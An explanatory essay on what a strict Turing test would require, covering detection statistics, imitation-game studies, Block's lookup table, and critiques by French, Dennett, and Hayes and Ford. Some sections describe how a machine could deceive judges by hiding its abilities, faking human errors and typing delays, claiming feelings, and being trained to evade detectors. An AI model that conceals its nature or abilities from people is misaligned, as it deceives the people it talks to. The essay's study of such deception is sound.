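Software learned more than people from the same kind of feedback because it had far more of it. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, a program that learns to sort items from labelled examples, to tell human answers from AI answers. Without access to the images, it recognised 72% of human image captions and 83% of AI ones, while people recognised 67% and 46%. In conversations, it judged one sentence at a time and was right about two times in three, while people who read the whole conversation recognised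 47% of the AI speakers. But when the researchers trained the classifier on only the few examples that people had received, people did better on captions and about as well on conversations.

The classifier also did worse on systems that were not in its training data. It still beat people on captions and word associations, but it did slightly worse than them on conversations. The rules of a strict test that allowed software would therefore have to specify whether judges could collect examples from the machine beforehand. If they could, a developer might change the machine's prompt just before the test to make those examples useless.

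### Judges who know the person

A test can also be harder if the machine has to pass as a particular person to people who know them. In the Personal Imitation Game, which Wellyanto and colleagues described in November 2026, a system built on ten years of private messages competed against the person it was imitating. Before testing the system, the researchers measured how well people do at the same task.

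Ten groups of three friends each played three rounds. One friend was the judge, one was the target and the third pretended to be the target. To give everyone a reason to try, the judge and the target each received $5 if the judge identified the target correctly, and the impersonator received $10 if not. Anyone who asked a personal question unrelated to the set topic forfeited the prize for that round.

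The judges identified their friend in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is not reliably better than guessing. How well the friends knew each other had no clear effect, since closeness helps the impersonator as much as the judge. In the closest group the judges were wrong all three times, and in the two next closest they were right every time. Friends with money at stake did little better than chance under these rules, so a machine that impersonates someone as well as a friend does has not necessarily captured much of the person.

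The rounds with the machine were less strict than those between people. Participants received $10 whatever their verdict. Nobody told them that one player might be a machine, so they were not looking for one. When the researchers asked at the end, 6 of the 20 said they had suspected an AI. The author also had to play two games at once in the rounds against his imitator, which may have made him act less like himself.

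The judges' comments show which weaknesses a longer or freer game would have tested in the system, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It overdid the author's habits, using too many emojis and the same greeting three times in one conversation. One judge called it incompetent, expecting the author to push back, but it did not. In another round, somebody mentioned New Orleans, where the author and the judge had been to a bachelor party. The author responded in his half of the game, but the system did not.

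Wellyanto and colleagues describe two related projects that also used judges who knew the person being imitated. In IMPersona, these judges mistook the best machine imitation for a human 44% of the time. In the other project, acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the person was to have written them. The machine replies did badly with acquaintances but much better with strangers.

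## What full indistinguishability would require

Passing any of these harder tests would show something only about the judges who took part. The claim that people cannot tell a machine from a person requires a condition that also covers judges who have not tried yet.

### The strict condition

A machine meets the strict condition if no judge in a stated class, working within a stated budget of time and tools, beats guessing by more than a stated margin. With the Greek letter ε for the margin:

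accuracy ≤ 1/2 + ε, for every judge in the class who stays within the budget

The detection advantage is how far the accuracy of the best of these judges exceeds 50%, so the condition requires it to be at most ε. Suppose the class is all adults, including experts on language models, the budget is 100 hours of conversation plus any software they can buy, and ε is 5 percentage points. The machine then fails if even one person finds a method that is right 56% of the time in the long run.

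A machine can also fail by seeming too human, since a judge could identify it by naming the more human-seeming participant as the machine. In the five-minute games that Jones and Bergen ran, this strategy would have identified GPT-4.5 with its persona 23 percentage points more often than chance.

Loose tests fit the same formula, with lay people as the class of judges and five minutes as the time limit. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) treats the Turing test as one case of a general condition whose definition includes the family of judges.

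Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, apply the condition to any two systems that exchange messages, such as one language model imitating another. They also consider the most demanding version, which allows every possible judge and sets no budget. They point out that nobody could test this version directly, because the machine might differ in any of infinitely many conversations.

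Full indistinguishability also needs a reference population, the group of people whose behaviour the machine must match. In *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of detecting AI-written text, Schnell (2026) argues that human writing has no single pattern, since a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write very differently. He recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the figure fell to 12%. The detectors had learned to recognise predictable wording, which is common among people writing in a second language. A judge who doesn't know the reference population can make the same mistake in a chat.

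### The parallel with cryptography

Cryptographers define security in almost the same way. A challenger secretly picks one of two sources, such as real encrypted messages or random noise, and shows the output to an adversary, who must say which it is. The adversary's advantage is how much better it does than guessing. The two sources are computationally indistinguishable if no adversary with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible advantage. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) proposes a way to keep prompts private when a model runs on someone else's computers, and it states its guarantee in this form. Its bound on the advantage depends on how many queries the adversary makes, just as a bound for the Turing test should depend on how long the judge can talk.

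Cryptographers also assume that the adversary knows how the system works and lacks only the key. An equivalent Turing test would let judges study the model for weeks beforehand, collect samples of its conversations and read typical persona prompts. Most live tests have allowed none of this.

Cryptographers can often show that breaking a system would require solving a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve. No comparable argument exists for conversation, so the only evidence that a machine meets the strict condition would be that capable judges have tried and failed to tell it from a human.

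A strict test also needs a rule against shared secrets. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the example of a judge that asks for a password known only to the kind of system the machine is imitating. The machine would fail because it doesn't know the password, however good its imitation was. If a human judge and a human witness agreed on a code word in advance, the judge could identify the witness every time without learning anything about the machine.

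### How far apart two sources are

The detection advantage depends on how much the machine's conversations differ from people's, which can be measured exactly by the total variation distance. To calculate it, one finds the probability of every possible conversation when the witness is a person and when the witness is the machine, adds up the differences between the two probabilities, ignoring minus signs, and halves the total. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical for every conversation and 1 if people and the machine never produce the same conversation. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) gives an equivalent definition, the largest gap between the two sources in the probability of any event. An event could be "the witness makes a typing error" or some complicated combination of features.

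In a two-party test where half of the witnesses are machines, the distance fixes how well the best judge can do:

best possible accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × total variation distance

Schnell's explanation is that the best judge attributes each conversation to whichever source produces it more often, and is wrong whenever it came from the other one. These errors come from the overlap between the two columns, so no better method can remove them. The best judge is right 55% of the time at a distance of 0.1 and 75% of the time at 0.5. A margin of 5 points therefore allows a distance of at most 0.1.

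The formula can also be used to calculate a minimum distance from any judge's accuracy. For example, GPTZero classified 77% of single conversations correctly when Hager and colleagues tested it, so the distance between the human and machine conversations in their set must be at least about 0.55. The set includes ELIZA and other weak machines, so the figure for GPT-4.5 alone could be lower.

In a live test the judge influences which conversations take place, so Schnell takes the largest distance that any questioning strategy can produce. A judge who picks each question after reading the last answer can do at least as well as one with a fixed list, because they could ignore the answers and ask the questions on that list.

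Mitropolsky and colleagues found that extra turns helped only capable judges. In one of their games, Claude Opus 4.6 had to tell whether it was talking to another copy of itself or to Gemini 3.1 Pro imitating it. It was right 40% of the time with one turn and 90% with three or more. Gemini, judging Claude's imitation of it, improved from 20% to 70–80% with three to five turns. A much smaller model, Ministral 8B, almost always accepted Gemini's imitation, however many turns it had. This fits the mixed evidence on time limits in tests with human judges, since extra time helps only judges who know what to ask.

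### Small flaws over many conversations

A difference too small to notice in one chat can become obvious over many. Suppose a cue, such as a joke in the first few messages, appears in 50% of chats with people and 60% of chats with the machine. After a single chat, the best judge answers "machine" if the cue appeared and "human" if it did not. This judge is right about 60% of machines and 50% of people, or 55% overall.

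Over 100 chats with the same witness, the cue should appear about 50 times if the witness is a person and about 60 times if it is the machine. Chance typically shifts these counts by about 5, so a judge who draws the line at 55 is right about 84% of the time. Over 400 chats, the expected counts are 200 and 240, chance shifts them by about 10, and the judge is right about 98% of the time.

The table also includes two smaller flaws. In the first, the machine shows the cue in 51% of chats instead of 60%. In the second, it makes a mistake that people never make, such as printing a software error message, in one chat out of 100. Each figure in the table is the best judge's accuracy.

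| Chats with the same witness | Cue in 50% of human chats, 60% of machine chats | Cue in 50% and 51% | Slip in 0% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 20 | 67% | 52% | 59% |
| 100 | 84% | 54% | 82% |
| 400 | 98% | 58% | 99% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 84% | Over 99.9% |

With a margin of 5 points, the machine in the second column passes a test of one chat but fails a test of 20. To stay within the margin over 100 chats, it would have to show the cue as often as people do, to within about 1.3 percentage points, and do the same for every other cue a judge might count. The last column shows that a rare blunder is almost as damaging as a frequent bias. The strict condition needs a budget because a margin for one chat implies very little about a hundred.

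The calculation assumes that the judge knows how often the cue appears in each kind of chat, and that the chats are independent. One long conversation can replace many short ones if it gives the cue many chances to appear. But a judge who meets 100 different strangers, each of whom may be a person or a machine, cannot pool the evidence and remains at 55% for each. Someone chatting with a single stranger therefore has much less evidence to use than a website that can see everything an account has written.

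### What theory says about detecting AI text

Researchers have used the total variation distance between human and machine text to argue both that detection is bound to fail and that it will always be possible. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that this distance limits how well any detector can perform, and that the limit falls as machine text becomes more like human text. In its experiments, the estimated distance shrank as language models became more advanced. Someone trying to avoid detection can reduce it further by having a model imitate human writing.

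*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that if human and AI text differ at all in distribution, the statistical distance between collections of samples from each approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. Detection is therefore always possible with enough samples.

Schnell sees no contradiction between the two results. The discouraging one concerns texts of a fixed length as models improve, and the encouraging one concerns how much text a judge needs when some difference remains. For a cue like the one in the table, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of chats required. Detection therefore takes more text as models improve, but it becomes impossible only if a model is perfect. Schnell adds that a longer text doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because the added text helps only if people and machines still differ in it.

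### The test as an interactive proof

Judges can also confirm that a machine has an ability by questioning it repeatedly. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, borrows an idea from computer science in which a "verifier" who cannot check a claim herself becomes convinced of it by questioning a "prover".

His example concerns two large networks of points joined by lines. The prover claims that they have different structures, which would take the verifier far too long to check. She secretly picks one of them, redraws it with its points rearranged, and asks which one it came from. If the structures differ, a prover who can tell them apart always answers correctly. If they are the same, he can only guess, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly in each round. His chance of guessing correctly in 20 straight rounds is less than one in a million. The verifier can make this chance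 as small as she likes by adding rounds, but it never reaches zero.

In Shieber's version of the Turing test, the judge is the verifier and the machine is the prover of the claim that it can respond sensibly to almost any line of conversation. Suppose the judge samples at random from all possible conversations, and the machine handles at least 75% of the sample. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance of it doing this well would be less than about 1 in 500 with 100 samples, and less than 1 in 10²⁷ with 1,000.

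Shieber was answering the philosopher Ned Block, who had imagined a machine that looks up a stored reply for every possible conversation of up to an hour. Shieber calculated that even a store the size of the observable universe could hold at most about 10²⁰⁰ bits, enough to cover conversations of only about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. A machine that passes longer unrestricted tests must therefore be working out its replies.

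Bradford and Wollowski's *A Formalization of the Turing Test* (1994) had already described the test as an interactive proof, but with the judge as the prover.

Shieber's proof concerns the ability to answer questions sensibly, which is a much weaker requirement than indistinguishability. A machine that answered every question sensibly and never made a typing error would convince his verifier, but a judge who counted typing errors would identify it as a machine. His figures also assume that the judge samples from all possible conversations, while most judges in real tests make small talk.

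He points out two weaknesses of any strict test. The first is that an interactive proof convinces only the verifier, because an onlooker cannot know whether the verifier and the prover arranged the questions beforehand. A developer's published transcripts therefore prove little, and doubters need a chance to question the machine themselves. The second is that a machine could secretly pass the judge's questions to a person and return the answers. Block described a beginner who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Experimenters therefore have to cut the machine off from human help during the test.

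### Reaching human abilities and hiding greater ones

To meet the strict condition, a machine must match people both where it is worse than they are and where it is better. Turing's contemporaries thought mainly about the first task because computers of the time could barely handle language. Today's models must also hide much of what they can do.

To hide its skill at arithmetic, a machine would have to make the kinds of mistakes people make. In Turing's own example, the witness's wrong sum is the one a person would get by forgetting to carry a 1 into the hundreds column. A model told to make occasional mistakes could easily get a digit wrong in a way that a forgotten carry wouldn't explain. A judge who set 50 sums could check whether the errors were ones people typically make, and whether they became more frequent as the sums got longer.

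Timing would have to match too. Jones and Bergen's delay formula ignores difficulty, so a witness using it answers a hard sum as quickly as an easy question whose answer is the same length. A judge with a stopwatch could notice this within a few dozen questions. Developers could fix it by making the delay depend on difficulty, but they would need to know how much hard questions slow people down. A judge who could see each keystroke would also expect bursts of typing, hesitations and corrections. The tests so far have shown judges only finished messages, so they give no evidence about whether software can imitate this.

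The gaps in the machine's knowledge must also form a believable pattern. A persona prompt can make a model deny knowing something, which works in short games. But people's knowledge is connected. Someone who can name the parts of a boiler has probably worked with one and will know what it costs to repair. Over 200 questions, the machine's gaps would have to fit one education and one working life, and each of its answers would have to reflect what its character would know.

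### A life that holds together

In a short game the machine can invent a home town and a job as needed, but over several hours it has to stay consistent with everything it has invented. Fifty facts about its life make 1,225 pairs that might conflict, such as an age and a graduation year. A judge with internet access can also check whether a school it named existed or whether the train from there takes an hour. Putting an invented biography in a model's instructions should prevent simple contradictions, but no published experiment has had a skilled judge spend hours checking one. Perfect consistency would be suspicious too, because people misremember dates and tell the same story differently each time.

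In a test lasting several days, the machine would have to change as a person does. People sleep, catch colds, follow the news and forget some of what they said earlier. Software that supplies the model with the entire conversation gives it a better memory than any person's, so the machine would have to forget selectively. GPT-4's drift in the X-Turing experiments suggests that keeping up a character for that long is hard, though newer models may be steadier. Even the longest games, in Finland, provide no evidence about tests lasting days.

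Imitating a known individual is harder still. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a project of 19 preregistered studies on "digital twins", models that were given more than 500 of a person's survey answers and then predicted that person's other responses. The correlation between the predicted and actual responses was only 0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Wellyanto and colleagues conclude that a model can match a population "while missing the person".

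A closer look at its target can make a machine's imitation less convincing. When Mitropolsky and colleagues let models question a sample of their target before the game, Gemini's imitation of Claude became almost undetectable, but its imitation of Mistral Large got worse. The researchers suspect that the imitator sometimes exaggerated whatever it had just seen. Wellyanto's system made a similar mistake when it overused its author's emojis.

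### Variety across copies

One witness who answers "oak" when asked to name a tree is not suspicious, but if a thousand accounts all give that answer, someone is probably running them from one model. A strict test with many chats would expose this sameness even if each conversation were convincing on its own.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, measured how uniform language models' answers are by giving 105 models 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and asking for a one-word answer. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and rose 92% for flowers. When the request was to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer accounted for at least 80% of the total. In 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare with records of what people say, the models' answers were more uniform than people's.

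Models that didn't give the usual answer mostly gave the same alternative. For condiments, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard. A model can also give an unusual answer but repeat it, as when Claude Fable 5 chose gouda as its cheese all eight times. If one person in five would say gouda, eight people in a row would do so about one time in 400,000.

Parikh's panel included recent models such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the problem is current. However, he gave the models no persona, and those that developers had tuned to play characters were more varied. Their answers matched those of other models about half as often as the answers from the leading American laboratories' models did. An operator could also give every copy a different biography, but the biographies would have to produce the same spread of answers as a real population. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature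 variations* (2026) found that models differ considerably in how well their word associations capture the diversity of human ones, and that the result also depends on the settings and the cue word.

### Questions about unconscious associations

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French proposed some of the hardest questions a judge could ask. He called them "subcognitive" because the answers depend on unconscious associations that people build up by living. The judge first puts the questions to a sample of people, then to both witnesses, and decides that the human is the witness whose answers are closer to the sample's average.

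One version uses reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread", and the judge could compare how much each pair of words speeds up each witness. In another version, the judge asks witnesses to rate how good a name "Flugly" is for a child's teddy bear and for a glamorous film star, or how well dry leaves serve as hiding places and grand pianos as wheelbarrows. The fact that children hide in piles of leaves isn't in any dictionary, and a judge can make up new words and pairings indefinitely.

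*Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) extended the method to the body and to smells, such as those of a hospital corridor or burning rubber. In one test, the witness presses both palms together, folds down the two middle fingers so that their knuckles touch, and tries to separate the other pairs of fingertips one at a time. The ring fingers will not part. A person discovers this by trying it, while a machine without hands needs a detailed model of the muscles. Because French published the answer, it may be in a language model's training data. A judge would therefore need to invent new experiments.

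French argued that no machine could pass such a test without having lived as people do. In 2001 Peter Turney disputed this with a program that answered subcognitive questions by counting how often words appeared together on 350 million web pages. French's side replied in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* that the program failed on simple examples because it ignored context and the relations between words, and that a clever judge would expose it even if it could answer many of the questions.

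Language models have weakened French's case considerably. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models how similar pairs of sensory stimuli were. The answers correlated with people's in all six datasets and reproduced the colour wheel. *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* reports that newer models come closer than older ones to people's average ratings of how strongly a word involves the senses and the body, although the agreement was only moderate. Models evidently pick up many sensory associations from people's descriptions.

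French's own scoring rule would now help some machines. Suppose people rate dry leaves as hiding places at 4 on average, but individual ratings typically differ from that by 2 points. A machine that always gave the average would be closer to it than almost any real person, so French's judge would declare it human. A better rule would also check whether a witness's ratings differ from the average as much as individual people's do.

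Open questions reveal more than ratings do. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models to list the properties, situations or associations that came to mind for 293 abstract nouns, and sorted the answers into categories such as bodily experience, emotion and verbal association. It then measured how closely each model agreed with people about which words call up which kinds of answer. The best correlation was 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. The corresponding correlations in a second experiment with different words were 0.37 and 0.92. Larger models did not do reliably better.

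When the same models rated words on scales that the researchers supplied, they fell only about 0.1 short of human agreement. So models can produce human-like associations when asked directly, but they do not use them the way people do when answering freely. A judge should therefore ask witnesses what a word brings to mind, and do this for many words, because the correlations compare group averages and one person's answers vary far more. The models were also answering as themselves, and although rewording the prompts did not close the gap, a detailed persona might narrow it.

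### Judges who keep improving

The strict condition depends on the tools a judge can use. Because those tools improve, a model that meets the condition today could fail it in a year without changing.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPTZero judged the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games more accurately than the original judges did. GPTZero's accuracy stayed between 79% and 100% across conversations of different lengths and did not steadily improve with length. Hager and colleagues also trained a small language model on labelled transcripts. It was right 78% of the time, while a program that considered only how often each word appeared was right 47% of the time. People and machines evidently differed more in how they combined words than in which words they used. However, the trained model had seen examples from the same machines, which a judge facing a new machine would not have.

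Developers can use the same tools. Hasan and colleagues turned a list of telltale traits into a score and trained models to raise it. This reduces the difference in the traits the score measures, but a judge can look at others. Mitropolsky and colleagues suggest using the contest itself to train models, which would take turns imitating and detecting one another so that both skills improve together.

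## Whether a strict test is a meaningful task

A machine that met the strict condition would match people in everything that typed conversation can reveal. Critics doubt this would be worth achieving. Some think the test measures resemblance to people rather than intelligence, and others think a machine with no intelligence could pass it.

### Intelligence or humanness

French devised his questions about unconscious associations as part of an argument against using the test to measure intelligence. He agreed with Turing that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but thought only something that had lived a human life could pass, so a machine might fail and still be highly intelligent.

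French made the point with a parable about a Nordic island where the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot define flight, so they agree on a test. They follow a real seagull and an inventor's machine on two radar screens, run any experiment they like, and certify that the machine can fly if they can never tell which is which. The test rightly rules out bullets and soap bubbles, but helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and hummingbirds would also fail it, and perhaps even seagulls from other islands. French concluded that the Turing test likewise detects only human intelligence, shaped by a particular culture.

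A creature could also fail the test because of its body. French imagined a being exactly like a person except that its eyes are on its knees. Cycling, crawling and walking down a crowded corridor would feel different to it, so it would associate ideas differently. A judge with the right questions could pick it out, even though nobody thinks intelligence depends on where the eyes are. Since typed questions can reveal bodily differences, French saw no need for harder versions such as the Total Turing Test.

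He also thought that banning such questions would not repair the test. Someone who has not eaten for ten days might count shoes as food, and understanding why takes the same associations that the ban is meant to exclude. A judge who avoided all such questions could ask for the capital of France, but could not test analogy or judgement.

Turing conceded in 1950 that the game might be unfair to the machine, since a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly and give himself away by his slow, inaccurate arithmetic. He added that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, but thought it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, takes this passage to show that Turing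 meant the test as a sufficient but not a necessary condition for intelligence.

That answers French's objection for passes, but it does not make failures informative, and a very hard test will mostly produce failures.

Language models have learned many human associations from text without living a human life, which weakens one part of French's case. Evidence from the five-minute games strengthens another part. Few judges tested knowledge or reasoning, and ignorance was one of the best signs that a player was human, so Jones and Bergen suggest that the test may measure humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly.

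French also complained that the test does not measure degrees of intelligence, such as the differences between a spider, a dog and an eight-year-old child. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* similarly objects that an all-or-nothing test gives no idea of what partial success would look like. Win rates partly answer this objection, since they put ELIZA, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on one scale. But they measure how well a machine passes for a person, and the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model any more intelligent.

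### Whether the goal did harm

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford urged AI researchers to give up the test as a goal, partly because of the kind of machine it rewards. To beat a real person, they argued, a machine must monitor the impression it makes, hide any inhuman talents and lie when necessary. They called such a machine "an artificial con artist". Their example was a Loebner Prize winner that mistyped words on purpose, then backspaced to correct them at human speed.

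They also thought the test led the field to disown its successes. By 1995, engineers had built AI techniques into cameras, copiers and cars, but people rarely called these products AI because they were nothing like a person. A 1994 article in *The Atlantic* dismissed traditional AI as a backwater, partly because no program could hold a convincing conversation. Hayes and Ford replied that there are already plenty of people, and that computers are often useful precisely because they are unlike us.

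They compared the goal with early attempts at flight. For centuries inventors copied birds, and around 1900 one of them patented a flying suit with feathered wings. Progress came when the Wright brothers treated power, lift and stability as separate problems and solved each by whatever means worked. Aeroplanes can now fly at three times the speed of sound, although they still can't do some things birds can, such as land on a branch.

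The history of language models only partly fits this comparison. Developers train chatbots to be useful assistants, and a chatbot that behaves like one usually fails the Turing test. In that respect, the field has done what Hayes and Ford wanted. But the models acquired their abilities by learning to predict what people would write next, which is a form of imitation. This method worked very well, even though hardly anyone who used it was trying to build a machine that could pass for a person.

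### Dennett's defence

In *Can Machines Think?* (1985), Dennett argued that many of Turing's readers had misunderstood the purpose of the game. He thought Turing had wanted to end a philosophical dispute by proposing a test severe enough to satisfy any sceptic, not to offer psychologists a research tool.

Dennett used a mock test for great cities to explain why a few questions can reveal so much. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. None of these things makes a city great, but a city that offers them all will almost certainly offer much else. Similarly, a witness who can explain why a winter's day would spoil a line of Shakespeare can presumably do many things the judge never asks about.

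The inference fails if someone prepares for the test. Dennett imagined a small town that hires some musicians, a few basketball players and a cook, and rents a cheap Rembrandt. It would meet every condition for a great city without being one. *The flawed Turing test*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this its main objection, relying on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. A machine built to pass the test is therefore less impressive than one that passes by accident. Persona prompts and training a model on a score for human-likeness are both preparation of this kind.

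A judge who is free to ask anything can respond by asking for something the town did not expect, so Dennett defended only the unrestricted test, which he thought was strong enough if judges used it well. His argument supports strict tests but gives little support to a five-minute chat about the witness's weekend, which is easy to prepare for. He still saw some value in looser contests, and wrote in his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008) that they had taught people unexpected things about what machines can do.

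### Which people, which judges and which year

In *Has AI Succeeded*, Rapaport (2026) argues that there is no single Turing test to pass. He borrows Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation with an ordinary person who has no particular reason for suspicion and aggressive probing by an expert. The same model can pass the first and fail the second. Rapaport adds that ordinary judges compare the machine with ordinary people, while experts may compare it with an ideally intelligent person who has every ability they consider essential.

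Hayes and Ford objected, more radically, that the test has no stable endpoint. Their example was the man-woman game. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women tended to use more colour words than men, saying "crimson" or "scarlet" where a man would say "red". A good judge would know this, so a good impostor would have to know it too. Researchers may always discover another difference, which the impostor would then have to learn as well.

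Judges' expectations also change. When Pascal described his calculator in the seventeenth century, scholars were astonished that a machine could do arithmetic, which few people could do. In 1991 a Loebner judge took a woman for a machine because she knew so much about Shakespeare. Hayes and Ford added that if two people played against each other, one of them would have to lose, so half of humanity would fail the test.

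People can also struggle to pass as a different kind of person, as the Finnish Somalis did, without anyone concluding that they are not human or not intelligent.

These objections count against a test that does not specify its terms. An experimenter could instead claim that a machine is indistinguishable, to within 5 percentage points, from adult native speakers of English in the United States, for any judge with a month's training and ten hours of conversation. This claim is exact, and a single judge with a reliable method could refute it.

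Changing expectations also matter less in a strict test than in a loose one, because the strict condition concerns the best judge in the class, who relies on real differences. A pass should still be reported with a date, because later judges may have better tools.

The choice of population depends on what the experimenter wants to know, so an exact definition of the test does not determine it. A bank worried about fraud needs to know whether a machine can imitate a particular customer to the staff who deal with that customer. Someone comparing machines with people in general ability should include experts among the people, because passing for a bored student shows much less than passing for an expert.

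### The machine that looks everything up

The best-known argument that even a strict pass would not demonstrate intelligence is Ned Block's, although McDermott traces the basic idea to a remark by the computer scientist John McCarthy in 1956. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block begins by observing that two people can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite.

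Block imagines programmers who list every conversation of up to an hour in which one party replies sensibly throughout, and a machine that stores the list. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might choose whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and prints the next sentence. It repeats this after each new sentence from the judge, searching for conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far. It can therefore reply sensibly to anything the judge types within the hour.

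Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, which a test of behaviour alone cannot establish. Block would still count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. He rules out only certain ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up stored replies.

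One objection is that the test could have no fixed length, so the programmers would not know how long a list to prepare. Block replies that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted 500 years. A critic might say that people could go on forever if they did not die, get bored or run out of memory. But that is a claim about people's inner workings, which Block's opponents were trying to leave out of their definition of intelligence.

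Another reply, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, is that the fault lies in the machine's use of language and not in its inner process. McDermott instead questions whether the machine is as unintelligent as it seems. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could turn it into a faster program that looks up its replies in a table, much as a programmer may replace a slow calculation with a list of answers. McDermott argues that if the original program was intelligent, nobody can simply assume that the table is not. His argument shows that the toaster comparison needs more support. But if the procedure works out every reply in advance, the thinking may have happened during the conversion, and the table may only replay the results.

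### How large the table would be

Block estimated that his list would contain 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He started from a published figure of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour of conversation. McDermott estimated that there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages for a single turn, assuming the judge's messages are up to 500 characters long and made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words.

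Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. One imaginable exception is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly. Copeland and Proudfoot answer, in a passage McDermott quotes, that Turing never offered a definition. They say he claimed only that a machine that does well in the game does in fact think, and a machine that cannot exist is not a counterexample to that claim.

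This reading fits Turing's text better because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes, he thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to discuss. So Block's argument succeeds against the definition, but whether it matters for a real test depends on which machines could exist.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) extended his earlier calculation to estimate how long a test a memorizing machine could pass. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about 5 bits, or roughly 17 bits a second. At that rate, each extra second of conversation multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. For most of his estimates, he assumed that the machine could store one bit in every Planck volume, a space far smaller than any particle. He called this assumption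 a gross overestimate.

| Size of the store | Storage density | Longest conversation it could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Observable universe, ignoring the time signals take | One bit per Planck volume | 37 seconds |
| Largest useful size, given the speed of light | One bit per Planck volume | 27 seconds |
| The Earth | One bit per Planck volume | 25 seconds |
| One mile in radius | One bit per Planck volume | 23 seconds |
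| One mile in radius | A trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 6 seconds |

Making the universe ten times wider would add only about 0.6 seconds to the first figure. The second figure is lower because the machine has to fetch each reply before the conversation ends, and a signal from a distant part of the store would arrive too late. In a blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber concluded that a memorizing machine could pass a test only if it lasted no more than a few seconds.

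McDermott points out that a real memorizing machine would also need to store timings for its replies, because Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The simpler version of Block's machine stores one reply to each remark, so two judges who typed the same things would get identical answers and could expose it by comparing transcripts.

Shieber's formula also shows that today's language models are not lookup tables like Block's machine. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, or about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. A table of that size could cover less than three seconds of conversation, but LLaMa won more than half of its fifteen-minute games. Although it may reuse phrases from its training text, it must be working out most of its replies.

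### Thinking and consciousness

A machine that passed a long, unrestricted test would therefore have shown that it can work out sensible replies on almost any subject, keep track of what it has said, and predict how people would react. Many people would call this thinking. Others would ask whether the machine produces its replies in the right way. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows written rules so well that readers outside think a Chinese speaker wrote the answers. He concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. Unlike Block's argument, Searle's applies to every program, so no Turing test result could support or refute it.

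Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Rapaport thinks that usage has changed but educated opinion has not. He also thinks that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people believe a model is intelligent, because that belief determines how much they rely on its answers.

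A pass would be much weaker evidence of consciousness than of intelligence. *The Annotation Game* (Harnad, 2008) distinguishes what a thinker does, which others can observe, from thinking, which is an internal state. In Block's example, a good actor can pretend to be in pain without feeling any. It is hard to see how anyone could perfectly pretend to be intelligent without being intelligent, and Block's exception requires an impossibly large table.

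The rules of the test further weaken this evidence. The machine's task is to seem human, so it has to claim feelings and memories whether or not it has any. If a judge asks what strawberries taste like or whether the witness is afraid of death, the machine must answer as a person would. Its answers therefore can't show whether it has experiences of its own.

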